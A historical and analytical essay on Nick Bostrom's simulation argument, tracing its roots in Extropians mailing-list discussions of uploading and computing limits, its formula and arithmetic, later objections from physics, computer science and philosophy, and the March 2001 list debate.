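# Bostrom's simulation argument and how Extropians and transhumanists received it

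## The Extropians and their estimates of future computing power, to early 2001

The philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote up the simulation argument in 2001 and published it in *Philosophical Quarterly* in 2003. He concludes that at least one of three propositions is true: almost no civilization like ours reaches a "posthuman" stage, with most of the technology that physical law and available resources allow; almost no posthuman civilization runs simulations of its ancestors; or we almost certainly live in a computer simulation. The argument does not establish which, though it is easy to confuse with the simulation hypothesis, the claim that we live in a simulation.

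The simulation argument depends on the ideas that a computer program could be conscious and that an advanced civilization would have enormous computing power to spare. Neither idea originated with Bostrom. Members of the Extropians list, a public email list where transhumanists met in the 1990s and early 2000s, had discussed both for years. One of the list's regular writers designed the giant computer that Bostrom used in his calculation.

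### The list and its members

Transhumanism is the view that people can and should use technology to go beyond current human biological limits. The Extropians were its optimistic, mostly libertarian branch. Max More and Tom Morrow started the magazine *Extropy* in 1988, and the Extropy Institute, which More led, ran their email list. Contributors to the list included the programmer Hal Finney, the economist Robin Hanson, the Swedish neuroscientist Anders Sandberg, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, and Robert Bradbury, who worked out designs for computers the size of a solar system.

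Bostrom belonged to the more academic side of the same movement. He and the philosopher David Pearce founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998, and he was the lead author of its *Transhumanist FAQ*. *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?* (Bostrom, 2001) shows the overlap with the list. In it he thanks Finney, Hanson and Yudkowsky for comments, and cites an unpublished manuscript by Bradbury alongside papers by Sandberg and Hanson from the *Journal of Evolution and Technology*, the association's journal.

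Members expected that people would one day "upload", or move their minds into computers, and many expected a "singularity", a burst of technological change too fast for existing institutions to follow. They disagreed about how soon and how completely these changes would come. In a July 1999 exchange, Mike Lorrey argued that a society could settle nearby stars without computers much more intelligent than humans, and compared belief in an imminent singularity to the early Christians' wait for the second coming. Bradbury (1999), in *SETSIs*, replied that self-replicating machines that double in number within minutes or hours could take planets apart within weeks, and that people who accepted the offer of a vastly larger mind would outlast those who declined it. Lorrey threatened to "nuke" anyone who tried this without a morality of coexistence.

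In that quarrel, Bradbury granted that some society might stop where Lorrey said, but replied that this was no argument that *all* civilizations would. The same point later applied to Bostrom's second proposition, because a reason for not running simulations supports that proposition only if it holds in virtually every posthuman civilization.

### Minds on silicon

Both men in that exchange assumed that an uploaded mind would be a mind. Philosophers call this assumption substrate-independence, the view that a suitable computation is conscious whether it runs on neurons or on silicon. Anyone who hopes to survive as an upload has to believe something like it, because otherwise uploading would kill them and leave only a convincing imitation.

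The roboticist Hans Moravec, of Carnegie Mellon University, had given the Extropians their standard picture of how a person might move from a biological brain to an electronic one. In *Pigs in Cyberspace* (1992), Moravec imagines a brain whose failing parts are gradually replaced by electronic equivalents that work at least as well, until nothing biological remains. The person's thoughts and awareness continue throughout. The thought experiment is persuasive because there is no step at which consciousness would obviously stop. It does not prove that consciousness survives, and a skeptic can reply that consciousness might fade while behavior stays the same. Moravec later stopped arguing the point. *Existence as Ascription* (1999) starts from the premise that properly designed minds in computers can have conscious experiences, as biological minds do.

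Bostrom assumed that a computer would have experiences if it reproduced the structure of a human brain's processes in fine detail, "such as on the level of individual neurons". Many of his readers would have granted a stronger assumption. He did not need substrate-independence to be a necessary truth, only to hold in fact, and he did not need every program that behaves like a human, in a Turing test for example, to be conscious. He took his assumption as given and referred doubters to the literature, so a reader who thinks that consciousness requires living tissue can reject the argument at this point.

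### Simulated lives before Bostrom

*Pigs in Cyberspace*, which the Extropians' magazine *Extropy* printed in March 1993, also contains an earlier version of the simulation argument. Moravec supposes that intelligent machines will spread through space and turn matter into computers. He estimates that the solar system has 10^56 atoms and that storing one bit takes 100 of them. A human being with body and immediate surroundings takes about 10^18 bits, so a city of a million takes 10^24, and the solar system could store 10^30 such cities. He argues that minds with that much capacity would sometimes recall the human past in enough detail that the people they remembered would be alive again inside the recollection. Even if these minds spent only an infinitesimal fraction of their energy on it, our whole history would run again many times and in many variations. Moravec concludes that the present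 moment "almost certainly is" one of these re-creations.

He made the statistical argument more bluntly in a 1990s interview, now in Elon University's online archive. He said that the robots will re-create us any number of times, while the original world exists at most once, so we are far more likely to be in a copy.

Moravec's argument is very close to Bostrom's counting, but it lacks Bostrom's other two propositions. Moravec assumed that the robots would arrive and that they would care to re-create us. If either assumption is false, there are no copies to count. Bostrom made the failure of each assumption an explicit alternative, so his conclusion has three parts instead of one.

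Moravec himself took a different direction in *Simulation, Consciousness, Existence* (1998), an essay that first appeared in the magazine *Telepolis* in 1996. He reasons that a simulation stays the same however indirectly a machine encodes it, and that with a large enough table of interpretations anything, even a clock or a rock, encodes every possible world. In his view, simulated people are conscious whether or not anyone outside can view them. But the essay does not estimate the odds that we are simulated, and its conclusion is hard to reconcile with any such estimate. If every possible world exists regardless of what anyone computes, the number of simulations that posthumans run makes no obvious difference to those odds.

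In February 1996 Lee Corbin raised the question in practical form on the list, in a post titled "The VR Solipsist". He asked readers to imagine that someone from outside opens a secret channel to them and persuades them that their whole experience is virtual reality, run by a completely reliable program that imitates a world with the technology of about the year 2000. If they killed themselves, they would really die. Corbin asked how their behavior would change. He thought he would stop caring about other people's feelings, except where they could retaliate, and would give up trying to improve the world beyond what benefited himself. He wondered if this was old-fashioned, since he had the impression that for many people nothing would change.

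Other people are not real in Corbin's simulation, and he would put off an old friend with an excuse because the friend "didn't really exist anyway". In Bostrom's ancestor-simulations, which simulate the entire mental history of humankind, everyone is conscious, so the main reason for callousness no longer applies. Corbin also stipulates that you know you are in a simulation, so the question of how likely that is doesn't arise. His message survives because Finney (2001) found it in his old files and reposted it on March 13, 2001, in *Re: How To Live In A Simulation*, a reply to an essay by Hanson.

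### What a brain computes

Bostrom added to these speculations by comparing the computing power that a human mind needs with the computing power that a posthuman civilization would have. He took his figures from the literature that the list's members had been reading.

| System | Operations per second | Whom Bostrom cites | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human brain | 10^14 | Moravec | Cost of imitating the retina, scaled up |
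| Human brain | 10^16 to 10^17 | Bostrom | Synapses and firing rates |
| Computer the size of a sugar cube | 10^21 | Eric Drexler | Design for a molecular machine |
| Computer with the mass of a large planet | 10^42 | Bradbury | Rough performance estimate |
| One-kilogram computer | 5×10^50 | Seth Lloyd | Limit set by physics |

Moravec started with the retina, the one piece of nervous tissue whose work engineers could already imitate. The retina sharpens contrast in the image before passing it on. Moravec estimated how much computing a program needs to do the same job, then multiplied by the ratio of the whole brain to the retina. This assumes that the rest of the brain does about as much computing for its size as the retina, and that a program with the same output is good enough, whatever the cells do internally. Bostrom credits the result, 10^14 operations per second, to Moravec's book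 *Mind Children*. But Moravec (1995), in *Bodies, Robots, Minds*, put the retina at about 10^9 operations per second and the brain at ten thousand times that, or 10^13. He estimated the requirement again in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), and by late 1999 people on the list were attributing the 10^14 figure to him.

Bostrom calculated his own figure from the brain's neurons and synapses. In round numbers, 10^11 neurons with 5,000 synapses each, and 100 signals a second at each synapse, give 5×10^16 signals per second. This calculation counts every signal at every synapse as one operation and assumes that no finer detail matters. Bostrom allowed that a simulation might also have to include the inner workings of synapses and of dendrites, the branches on which neurons receive signals, and that this would take more computing power. He expected savings to offset the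 increase, because much of the brain's fine structure is probably redundancy that makes up for unreliable components.

The spread between these numbers was familiar on the list. In December 1999, when IBM announced its Blue Gene supercomputer, Dan Hook noted that its 10^15 operations per second fell only two orders of magnitude short of the 10^17 that various people gave for a brain. Bradbury (1999), in *Re: Blue Gene*, replied with Moravec's estimate of 10^14 and then offered a lower one. If each firing of a neuron counts as one operation, the neocortex's 20 billion neurons, each firing 10 to 100 times a second, perform only 10^11 to 10^12 operations per second. Ralph Merkle, a nanotechnology researcher, had instead used energy to estimate the limit in *Brain limits*. A nerve impulse travels in jumps of about a millimeter, each of which dissipates 5×10^-15 joules, so a brain running on 10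 watts can manage at most 2×10^15 jumps per second.

The estimates run from 10^11 to 10^17, and most of the disagreement is about what to count. Bostrom's argument should use the high end, because his cautious premise about consciousness covers only a computer that copies the brain's structure down to the neurons. Moravec's figure is for a program that gets the same results by any means.

### What a machine could compute

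Drexler's sugar cube comes from *Nanosystems* (1992), his technical book on machines built atom by atom. It computes with tiny sliding rods instead of transistors. Nobody had built one; the number is an estimate of what known physics seemed to permit. The estimate leaves out the cooling and power supply, which determine how large the design can grow. According to Bradbury (1999), in *Re: Matrioshka Brain detail*, one such cube would consume 10^5 watts, about the output of a car engine, and would use tens of percent of that to pump coolant. A planet-sized computer would use more than 99.999 percent of its power for pumping. Later the same day, in *Reversible computing & MBrains*, Bradbury quoted Drexler's statement that the heat from densely packed logic of this kind "exceeds any possible means of cooling", and inferred that nobody could run even a solid cubic meter of it for long.

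That ruled out the "Jupiter brain", a planet-sized computer that transhumanists had been imagining for some years. In *M-Brains trump J-Brains*, Bradbury (1999) proposed a replacement in July 1999 and named it the Matrioshka brain, after the Russian nesting dolls. It consists of shells of small computers orbiting a star. The innermost shell runs on starlight and radiates its waste heat outward, and each further shell runs on the heat from the one inside it, at a lower temperature. The last shell radiates into space at close to the temperature of the cosmic background. Bradbury thought that a single shell could use about 30 percent of a star's power and a nested set 80 to 90 percent.

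Bostrom describes the source of the 10^42 figure only as a computer with a mass "on order of large planet", but it would also need a star to power it. If a cube performs 10^21 operations per second on 10^5 watts, the Sun's entire output of about 4×10^26 watts can run 4×10^21 cubes, which together perform 4×10^42 operations per second. Bradbury's 1999 announcement implies a similar figure. He gave the Matrioshka brain 10^15 to 10^16 times the thinking capacity of the whole human population. At 10^17 operations per second for each of six billion brains, that is between 6×10^41 and 6×10^42. A planet's mass is reasonable, since Bradbury expected radiators and coolant to far outweigh the computers, but that mass has to be spread around a star.

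Bostrom's argument survives the omission, but the idea of a posthuman civilization changes. A planet of Jupiter's size at Jupiter's distance catches about two billionths of the Sun's light. At the same efficiency, that would run roughly 10^34 operations per second, a hundred million times less than Bostrom's figure, though a planet with its own fusion plants could do better until heat became the limit. An ancestor-simulation, which Bostrom estimated at 10^35 operations at most, would then take about ten seconds instead of a fraction of a microsecond. But a posthuman civilization would have to enclose its sun before it had the computer in Bostrom's example. Bostrom adds that it might build "an astronomical number" of such machines, which would mean expanding across a galaxy if each needed its own star.

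The 10^42 figure is also uncertain in itself. Bradbury called his manuscript "more a collection of notes" than a formal presentation, and other members disputed the design. Wei Dai, a computer engineer, objected that its parts would pollute one another with waste heat. Computing has to produce heat only when it erases information, so Dai preferred a single supercooled sphere that would send its unwanted bits elsewhere, perhaps into black holes. Bradbury answered that heat flows only outward in the nested design, and that extreme cold requires enormous radiators, which slow communication between the parts. Sandberg also had a cold design, a planet-sized, diamond-like computer called "Zeus". In an August 1999 exchange that Bradbury (1999) continued in *M-Brain memories*, Sandberg suggested that builders might use all the available matter and still need less than the star's full output.

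These disputes were about engineering, whereas Sandberg's 1999 paper on "Jupiter brains", *The Physics of Information Processing Superobjects*, dealt with the underlying physical limits. Bostrom cites it for the limits on how densely matter can process information. Lloyd published the most extreme figure in *Nature* in 2000. Quantum mechanics allows a system with energy E at most 2E/πħ elementary steps per second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. One kilogram of matter, converted entirely into energy, yields 9×10^16 joules, which gives a limit of 5×10^50 steps per second. Such a computer would be more like a fireball than a machine, and Bostrom mentions it only in a footnote, to show how far his working figure is below the limit. A planet of Jupiter's mass at Lloyd's limit would perform about 10^78 operations per second, 36 orders of magnitude more than the 10^42 that Bostrom used.

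Both papers were circulating on the list before Bostrom's first draft of May 2001. Bradbury (2001) gave members links to Sandberg and Lloyd in *Re: Kurzweil's new Singularity/AI page* on March 15, two days after Finney reposted Corbin's message.

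## The argument and its numbers, from the 2001 draft to the 2003 paper

For a couple of years, Bostrom had tried a rough version of the argument during coffee breaks at conferences on colleagues, who usually found it mildly interesting and moved on. In *The Simulation Argument FAQ*, Bostrom (2025) recalls realizing on an evening walk to the gym at Yale that he could make it rigorous. By the end of the workout he had the essential structure, a count of simulated and unsimulated people.

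### The count

In the published paper, Bostrom begins with three quantities:

- f_P is the fraction of civilizations at our level that survive to reach a posthuman stage.
- N is the average number of ancestor-simulations that a posthuman civilization runs.
- H is the average number of people who live in a civilization before it becomes posthuman.

An average civilization at our level contains H people who live outside any simulation. It has a chance f_P of becoming posthuman and running N ancestor-simulations, each with H people in it, so on average it adds f_P·N·H simulated people. The simulated fraction of everyone with human-type experiences is therefore

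f_sim = f_P·N·H / (f_P·N·H + H)

H cancels. Bostrom then splits N in two, because many posthuman civilizations may run no simulations at all. He writes f_I for the fraction of them that are interested in ancestor-simulations, or that at least contain some individuals with the interest and the resources, and N_I for the average number that those civilizations run. Since N = f_I·N_I,

f_sim = f_P·f_I·N_I / (f_P·f_I·N_I + 1)

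The product f_P·f_I·N_I is the number of simulated people for each unsimulated one. Suppose that one civilization in a hundred becomes posthuman and that one in a hundred posthuman civilizations runs ancestor-simulations. If each of them runs 1,000, the product is 0.1 and about 9 percent of people are simulated. If each runs a million, the product is 100 and about 99 percent are simulated.

For the simulated share to be at most half, f_P·f_I must be at most 1/N_I. If N_I is a trillion, at least one of the two fractions must be a millionth or less. So when N_I is huge, either f_P is close to zero, or f_I is close to zero, or f_sim is close to one, and these are Bostrom's three propositions. The larger N_I is, the closer to zero one of the fractions must be to keep most people out of simulations. If N_I is a trillion, a one percent chance of survival is far too high to do so by itself.

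If f_P is close to zero, we will almost certainly never become posthuman, but that doesn't mean we will die out soon. Humanity might stay near its present level of technology for a long time, or primitive societies might remain after civilization collapses.

If f_I is close to zero, virtually all posthuman civilizations must come to lack anyone both willing and free to run ancestor-simulations, which Bostrom calls convergence. They might share a moral objection to the suffering inside the simulations, but each civilization would also have to enforce a ban on its dissenters. Alternatively, posthumans might lose the desire to run the simulations because they might learn nothing from them and might get pleasure more efficiently by stimulating the brain's reward centers directly.

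If f_sim is close to one, simulated civilizations may run simulations of their own, and the computers at the bottom level would have to do the computing for all of them. Bostrom thought that simulating even one posthuman civilization might take too much computing power. In that case, we should expect our simulation to be shut down at about the time we become posthuman.

### The cost of an ancestor-simulation

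The argument requires N_I to be very large, and Bostrom supports this with computing estimates from Moravec, Bradbury and others. He multiplies 100 billion humans by 50 years each, by the number of seconds in a year, and by 10^14 to 10^17 operations per second for each brain, but gets the wrong product in both versions of the paper.

| | November 2001 version | 2003 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Seconds in a year | 3 million | 30 million |
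| Printed total (operations) | 10^32 to 10^35 | 10^33 to 10^36 |
| Total from the stated inputs | 1.5×10^33 to 1.5×10^36 | 1.5×10^34 to 1.5×10^37 |
| Claim about the planet-mass computer | Under 10^-7 seconds | Under a millionth of its power for one second |
| Same claim from the stated inputs, at the high end | 1.5×10^-6 seconds | 15 millionths |

A year has about 31.5 million seconds. Bostrom corrected that figure for publication and raised the total tenfold, but the new total was still about 15 times too low. The "one millionth" claim depends on which estimate of the brain's computing power one accepts. A computer that performs 10^42 operations per second can perform 10^36 in one second with a millionth of its power. An ancestor-simulation needs fewer than that only if a brain needs fewer than about 7×10^15 operations per second, so the claim is true with Moravec's estimate of 10^14 but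 false with Bostrom's own estimate of 10^16 to 10^17.

The conclusion does not depend on a factor of 15. Even at the highest estimate of the computation required, the planet-mass computer could complete about 67,000 ancestor-simulations per second. Using only a millionth of its capacity, it would complete about two million in a year, more than enough to put 99 percent of people in simulations in the example above. The Jupiter-sized computer that runs on sunlight alone would need about 25 minutes for each simulation, instead of ten seconds. In *Simulation Inferences*, the essayist Gwern supposes that Bostrom's printed estimate is five orders of magnitude too low, and notes that a one-kilogram computer at Lloyd's limit could still run millions or billions of simulated civilizations every second.

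### Brains first, scenery on demand

These totals cover only the simulation of brains. Sensory input would add a negligible amount, because the senses deliver at most about 10^8 bits per second, and Bostrom expected memory to be no tighter a constraint than speed. He called simulating the entire universe down to the quantum level "obviously infeasible" without new physics, but the simulators would only have to keep the people inside from noticing anything irregular.

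The simulators could leave out the microscopic structure of the Earth's interior and store distant stars in highly compressed form. They might need to simulate ordinary objects in inhabited places continuously, but could fill in microscopic detail only when someone looked. Computers are an exception, because people build them to exploit microscopic processes and then check the results, so the simulation might have to represent every logic element. Bostrom allowed that simulating our machines might one day take more computing power than simulating us.

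For the rest, the simulators would track what every person believes. When someone was about to use an electron microscope, the simulators would fill in a plausible image. If they made a mistake, they could edit the witnesses' memories, or go back a few seconds and rerun the scene. Bostrom gives no operation count for this supervision, which is the least supported part of his estimate. Members of the Extropians list argued about it.

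He also considered simulations of a single person among "shadow-people", who would behave like humans but have no experiences. It isn't clear whether shadow-people are possible, or how much computing power they would save. Most simulated people would live in these single-person simulations only if there were about 100 billion of them for every ancestor-simulation.

### Objections from physics and computer science

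Franco Vazza, an astrophysicist at the University of Bologna, has calculated the energy needed to simulate the physics itself. *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe* (Vazza 2025) uses the holographic principle, by which a region's surface area limits the information it can hold, and the minimum energy that thermodynamics requires to erase a bit.

| What the computer simulates | Bits | Energy to encode the starting state | For comparison |
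|---|---|---|---|
| Visible universe, to the Planck length | 3.5×10^124 | 9×10^101 joules | About 10^30 times the energy in the visible universe |
| Earth, to the Planck length | 10^75 | 3×10^52 joules | The mass of a globular star cluster, converted to energy |
| Earth, to the scale of neutrino observations | 1.7×10^51 | 4×10^28 joules | The Sun's output for two minutes |

An advanced civilization could afford to set up the coarser Earth, but not to run it. The IceCube observatory at the South Pole detects neutrinos that have crossed the whole planet. Vazza concludes that a simulation must resolve the Earth's interior to about 10^-21 centimeters and advance in steps of 4×10^-32 seconds. Even a black hole working as a computer at the limits of physics would need between 1.3 million and 100 million years for one simulated second. (The article prints 14 million years for the lower figure, but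 the 4.2×10^13 seconds it gives come to 1.3 million.)

This is a strong result against simulating all of the Earth's physics all the time on a computer in a universe like ours. Bostrom's simulation is far smaller. For each simulated second, Vazza's coarse Earth must update about 4×10^82 bits, while eight billion brains at 10^17 operations each need about 10^27 operations, about 55 orders of magnitude fewer.

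The dispute is over whether the shortcuts would work. Vazza grants that physics cannot exclude a simulation of one person's brain activity, but holds that a simulation of a world shared by many people "quickly escalates" into a detailed model of the Earth once they do experiments. Eliott Edge and Chad Ashton Brown replied with a commentary in the same journal (Edge and Brown 2026). In an essay about the commentary, *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, they object that Vazza gives no argument for this escalation, and that people's observations only have to agree when somebody makes them. Vazza (2026) answered on Mastodon that the article had tested the versions of the hypothesis that physics can test, and stood by the result.

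Edge and Brown make the stronger case, partly because Vazza concedes in a footnote that the simulator could keep astronomers busy with fake data using "modest" extra resources. People also observe neutrinos only as data from a detector, so if a simulator can fake what a telescope records, it is hard to see why it would have to simulate every neutrino's path through the Earth. But neither side has calculated the resources needed to keep all the faked data consistent. *Astrophysical Constraints on the Simulation Hypothesis for This Universe from a Biological Point of View*, a preprint, proposes a simulation driven by events and observers and predicts that it would need dramatically fewer resources.

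Bostrom replied to Vazza along the same lines, and added that complete simulations would matter little even if they were possible. The same resources could run vastly more simplified simulations than complete ones, so simulated people should expect to be in a simplified one. He gives similar answers to two older physics results. Beane, Davoudi and Savage proposed looking for distortions in cosmic rays that would appear if space were simulated on a uniform grid, but this would detect only simulations that use such a grid. Ringel and Kovrizhin found that classical computers cannot efficiently simulate certain quantum systems with a standard method, but simulators might have quantum computers or might fake the measurements.

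In *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis*, David Wolpert of the Santa Fe Institute asks which simulations are logically possible, regardless of the resources they would need. Wolpert (2025) starts from two assumptions, that a computer could calculate everything measurable in a universe and that a universe can contain a computer able to run any program. A universe that satisfies the second assumption can simulate one that satisfies the first. Using Kleene's recursion theorem, a result about programs that operate on their own code, Wolpert also proves that a universe satisfying both can simulate itself, including the computer that runs the simulation. This refutes the objection that such nesting is contradictory. Rice's theorem shows that many questions about such simulations can't be answered by any general procedure. Wolpert expressly leaves aside whether our physics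 permits the computer, so the paper doesn't rule out any simulation for requiring too many resources.

The argument relies on our physics, but if we live in a simulation, the laws we observe may not hold where the computer is. In *On the Simulation Argument and Selective Skepticism*, the philosopher Jonathan Birch makes a version of this objection, that Bostrom doubts some of our evidence about the world while relying on the rest. Bostrom replies that if we are not in a simulation, the evidence about computing is good and the argument holds, and if we are in one, the third proposition is true anyway. This reply works if the third proposition says only that we live in a simulation, but not if it says that f_sim ≈ 1, because we could be in one of a few simulations in a world where most people are not simulated.

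### From a fraction to a credence

The formula gives the fraction of people who are simulated. To get from that fraction to the probability that you are simulated, Bostrom uses what he calls the bland indifference principle. Under this principle, if a fraction x of observers like you are simulated and you have no evidence about whether you are one of them, your credence (degree of belief) that you are simulated should be x.

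Bostrom compares being simulated to carrying a stretch of "junk DNA" that x percent of people have and that has no noticeable effects. Anyone who has not taken a test should be x percent confident of carrying it, however much people differ in other ways. He also argues that if nearly everyone is simulated and everyone bets on being simulated, nearly everyone will win.

The principle applies only to the question of which observer you are. It does not require you to divide your belief evenly among theories about the world. A rule that did would lead to contradictions, because people can divide the possibilities in different ways.

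A member of the Everything list, an email list about theories on which all possible universes exist, objected that this was the Doomsday argument again. About 100 billion people have been born so far, and if trillions more followed, we would be among the very first. According to the Doomsday argument, that would be a surprising coincidence, so we should expect humanity to end sooner. The objector took as given that we are not simulated and that posthumans would run many simulations. He said it was the same faulty reasoning to conclude from this that almost no civilization becomes posthuman.

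Bostrom replied on December 2, 2001 that the Doomsday argument requires treating people with distinguishable experiences as interchangeable, whereas his own requires this only for people whose experiences nobody could tell apart. That understates what his argument requires, unless the simulations repeat our history exactly. In the 2003 paper he applies the principle to people with quite different lives, so long as nothing you know bears on which of them are simulated. He also gives a better answer to the objection there. The Doomsday argument requires you to reason as if you might be anyone in history, even though you know that you live in the early 21st century, whereas you have no comparable knowledge about whether you are in a simulation.

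Brian Weatherson's *Are You a Sim?* (2003) attacks the indifference principle itself. It accepts for the sake of argument that most human-like beings are simulated, but denies that we must therefore think we probably are. The main example concerns a rational woman who once stubbed her toe in such peculiar circumstances that almost nobody else has had the experience. A "suman" is either a human who has had this experience or a simulated person who has not. Nearly all simulated people are sumans, so if over 90 percent of people are simulated, almost as many are sumans. Indifference would make her confident both that she is simulated and that she is a suman. But she knows that she had the experience, so she is a suman only if she is human, and she cannot coherently be confident of both.

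Weatherson argues that no purely formal rule can repair the principle by excluding odd categories like "suman", about which she has relevant information. His reason is that one can just as well define "human" in terms of "suman". He then considers a version of the principle that governs only her beliefs before she has any evidence. This version gives Bostrom's result only if her later evidence has no bearing on whether she is simulated, and Weatherson sees no reason to grant that. On some theories of evidence, seeing a real dagger gives you different evidence from a simulated experience of one, even if you can't tell them apart.

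In *The simulation argument*, Bostrom (2005) answers the example and the point about evidence, and distinguishes his argument from the old brain-in-a-vat puzzle. On his website *The Simulation Argument*, he says that Weatherson misread the principle and left his arguments for it unanswered. He has a point about the bet, because if most human-like beings are simulated and all of them reason as Weatherson permits, most of them will be confidently wrong. Weatherson's case still damages any claim that the principle is a matter of pure logic, since the principle needs a prior judgment about which categories are natural.

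### The gap in the formula

Critics overlooked an error in the count for several years. H, the average number of people who live in a civilization before it becomes posthuman, cancels out of the formula only if civilizations that never run simulations have, on average, as many people as those that do. Suppose that nine civilizations become posthuman after a billion people each and run 1,000 ancestor-simulations each, while a tenth civilization never becomes posthuman but has 10^20 people. The formula gives a simulated share of 99.9 percent, but the true share is about one in ten million, and all three propositions are false.

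In *A Patch for the Simulation Argument*, Bostrom and Kulczycki (2011) describe this kind of case and offer two repairs. One adds the assumption that civilizations without simulations do not have vastly larger populations before any posthuman stage than civilizations that run them, for example no more than a million times larger. If 100 billion people is typical of civilizations that run simulations, the others would break the assumption only if they had more than 10^17 people each. With 20 billion people alive at a time, reaching that total would take about 100 million years. The argument still works if it allows for a millionfold difference, because even at the highest corrected estimate of the computation needed, one planet-mass computer working full time could run about two trillion ancestor-simulations in a year.

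The other repair counts only people at our point in history. We could rank everyone by how close their birth was to the making of the first one-megahertz processor. If you come billionth, any history that gets that far has exactly one person in your position, however many people it contains, so a huge population elsewhere no longer matters. This works as long as nothing else you know suggests that people in your position are mostly unsimulated.

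In *Correcting Errors in the Bostrom/Kulczycki Simulation Arguments*, Wehr reports finding serious errors in both repairs while translating them into formal logic. Wehr corrects the errors but argues that the corrected arguments are much less impressive than the originals, which gained force from vague expressions of size.

### What changed before publication

In the abstract of the November 2001 draft, Bostrom called it a "transhumanist dogma" that we have a significant chance of becoming posthumans who run ancestor-simulations, and concluded that this dogma was false unless we live in a simulation. In the published abstract, he changed "dogma" to "belief". He also dropped a footnote about the transhumanist expectation of posthuman powers within this century, and with it the reference to the *Transhumanist FAQ*. His challenge to transhumanists remained that anyone who expects our descendants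 to run many ancestor-simulations should think that they probably live in one.

The draft treats the probability that humanity will die out as equal to the fraction of civilizations that do, and takes only a sentence and a footnote to get from the fraction of observers who are simulated to the probability that you are. The published formula contains only fractions, and the indifference principle, which is meant to justify that second step, has its own section. A reader can therefore accept the fraction of simulated observers and reject the principle, as Weatherson did. Bostrom also replaced neurons with synapses in his example of how finely a simulation must copy the brain. In *The Simulation Argument* (Bostrom 2009), he restated the argument using "technological maturity" instead of a posthuman stage.

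In the published acknowledgements, Bostrom added Bradbury to the Extropians he had thanked in 2001. He also added John Leslie, a philosopher known for defending the Doomsday argument. In a footnote, he mentions that a "privately circulated earlier version" had prompted Hanson to write about how to live in a simulation.

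## The first debate on the Extropians list, March 2001

The debate began on the morning of March 13, when Hanson (2001) posted *How To Live In A Simulation* to the list. He wrote that films such as *The Matrix* had popularized the idea that we might live in a simulation, but that he had never seen anyone ask how to live if it might be true. He linked to an essay of the same name that tried to answer this. Over the next six days, at least a dozen members argued about his advice, the computers needed to run simulations, and whether a decent civilization would permit them.

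A draft of Bostrom's paper had prompted Hanson's essay, which cites it with the date March 2001. On March 15 Bostrom posted a link to the draft, a Word file on his website. Yet the November 2001 version and the published paper both date the first version to May 2001, at least seven weeks after Hanson had read a draft. Bostrom may have meant the first version he wanted people to cite. His later phrase "privately circulated" fits the copy Hanson read, but from March 15 anyone on the list could download the draft.

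### Hanson's advice

Hanson starts from the ordinary rule for deciding under uncertainty, which is to weigh each world you might be in by its probability. Even a modest chance of living in a simulation should therefore affect what you do, if your actions have different consequences there that you care about. He assumes common human preferences, such as living longer, avoiding pain and having influence. He guesses what future simulations will be like from present ones, and expects people to make some for research and perhaps the vast majority for entertainment.

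Hanson expects most simulations to cover a limited place and time, because simulating more detail takes more computing power. If every simulation faithfully reproduced the whole of human history, living in one would hardly change how people should act. His example of a limited simulation is a party at the turn of the millennium, staged for one guest from the future. If the guest leaves for the city, the simulators may erase the people at the party and create people in the street instead. Anyone at the party who wants to go on living should therefore keep the guest there and entertained. Saving for retirement or helping the poor in Ethiopia would be pointless, because the simulation would not extend that far in time or space.

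Nobody knows that they are at such a party, but Hanson claims that many possible simulations favor the same changes in behavior. He says people should live more for today, since most simulations would end before history does, and care less about distant strangers, who may be crude fakes. They should make the world look as if it will become rich, because the simulators' own past led to riches. They should also be entertaining, take part in pivotal events, and keep famous people happy in case one of our descendants is playing one of them.

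Finney counted 21 "if"s in the essay and thought he could find a plausible scenario for the opposite of almost every recommendation. For example, a world on its way to wealth might please simulators who want to see their own history again, but bore those exploring alternatives. He also didn't think a simulated person must want the simulation to last. One could hope instead that the simulators would rerun it often, or upload its inhabitants into the real world. Hanson replied that people raise the same complaint about every discussion of the future, including interstellar colonization and worlds of AIs, and that we should rely on our most confident predictions. That is a fair defense of forecasting, but the essay gives little reason for confidence beyond its analogy with today's entertainment.

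List member Mark Walker made a similar objection to Hanson's suggestion that it might be safe for many people to suspect they are simulated. Hanson had reasoned that people in the simulators' own past had suspected it too. Walker answered that safety depends on whether the experimenters want their "victims" to be unaware. Hanson replied that simulators studying their own history would want to include the suspicion but not any proof, since the suspicion was false in the original history.

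Finney also argued that if our descendants are simulating us, then humanity lasted long enough to build simulations, so perhaps we have a long future. Hanson called this a good point, but Bostrom did not accept it. He replied that a few surviving civilizations could run so many simulations that simulated people would be common even if nearly every civilization died out. The simulators might also end each simulation before it reached the computationally demanding posthuman stage. As consolation, Bostrom suggested that kind simulators might move us to a "heaven" that takes little computing, and perhaps reward us for good behavior.

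Yudkowsky had a different reason for disregarding the odds. Suppose there is one original Eliezer and a billion imitators. The chance of being the original is one in a billion, but Yudkowsky held that the original's actions carry a billion times as much weight, because the imitators duplicate his experience. The small chance and the large weight cancel, so he should act as the original would. This argument works if the simulations replay the original life exactly, but it fails for Hanson's party, where the simulated guests do things that nobody in the original history did.

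Hanson's advice to live for today is easier to defend than his other advice, because it assumes only that simulations tend to be shorter than real histories. But Bostrom's argument does not depend on any of this advice, and a reader can accept that at least one of his three propositions is true without living any differently.

### Nichols's fourth possibility

On the evening of March 13, Bostrom set out the three propositions in reply to Hanson, who had written in his first version that people who want rich descendants should hope to be living in a simulation themselves. (In the surviving revision of June 26, Hanson writes "expect" instead of "hope".) Bostrom thought the best outcome would be for almost no posthuman civilization to run ancestor-simulations, because simulated people risk termination.

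He also denied that we or our descendants will become posthumans who run ancestor-simulations. By November he had added an exception in case we live in a simulation. His argument requires this exception because simulated people could become posthuman and run their own simulations unless someone stopped them, and in March Bostrom claimed only that simulators would often stop them.

Steve Nichols, who believed that we are already posthuman, replied that Bostrom had left out a fourth possibility, that we could be the ancestors living the original lives on which any future simulations will be based. When Bostrom answered that this had negligible probability, Nichols challenged him to put numbers on "negligible" and "approaching one". Bostrom did not see how an arbitrary number would help, since his formula relates three quantities and gives a precise value for one only if you supply the other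 two. For readers who wanted something specific to think about, he suggested 1 percent and 99 percent.

Bostrom's propositions already cover Nichols's possibility that we are living original lives. If civilizations die out before they can run simulations, or never want to, then we are originals and one of Bostrom's first two propositions is true. If simulated people vastly outnumber everyone else, some people are still originals, but they are so small a share that, under Bostrom's indifference principle, none of us should expect to be one of them. Nichols was right that "negligible" needed explaining, because being an original is improbable only if there are many simulations.

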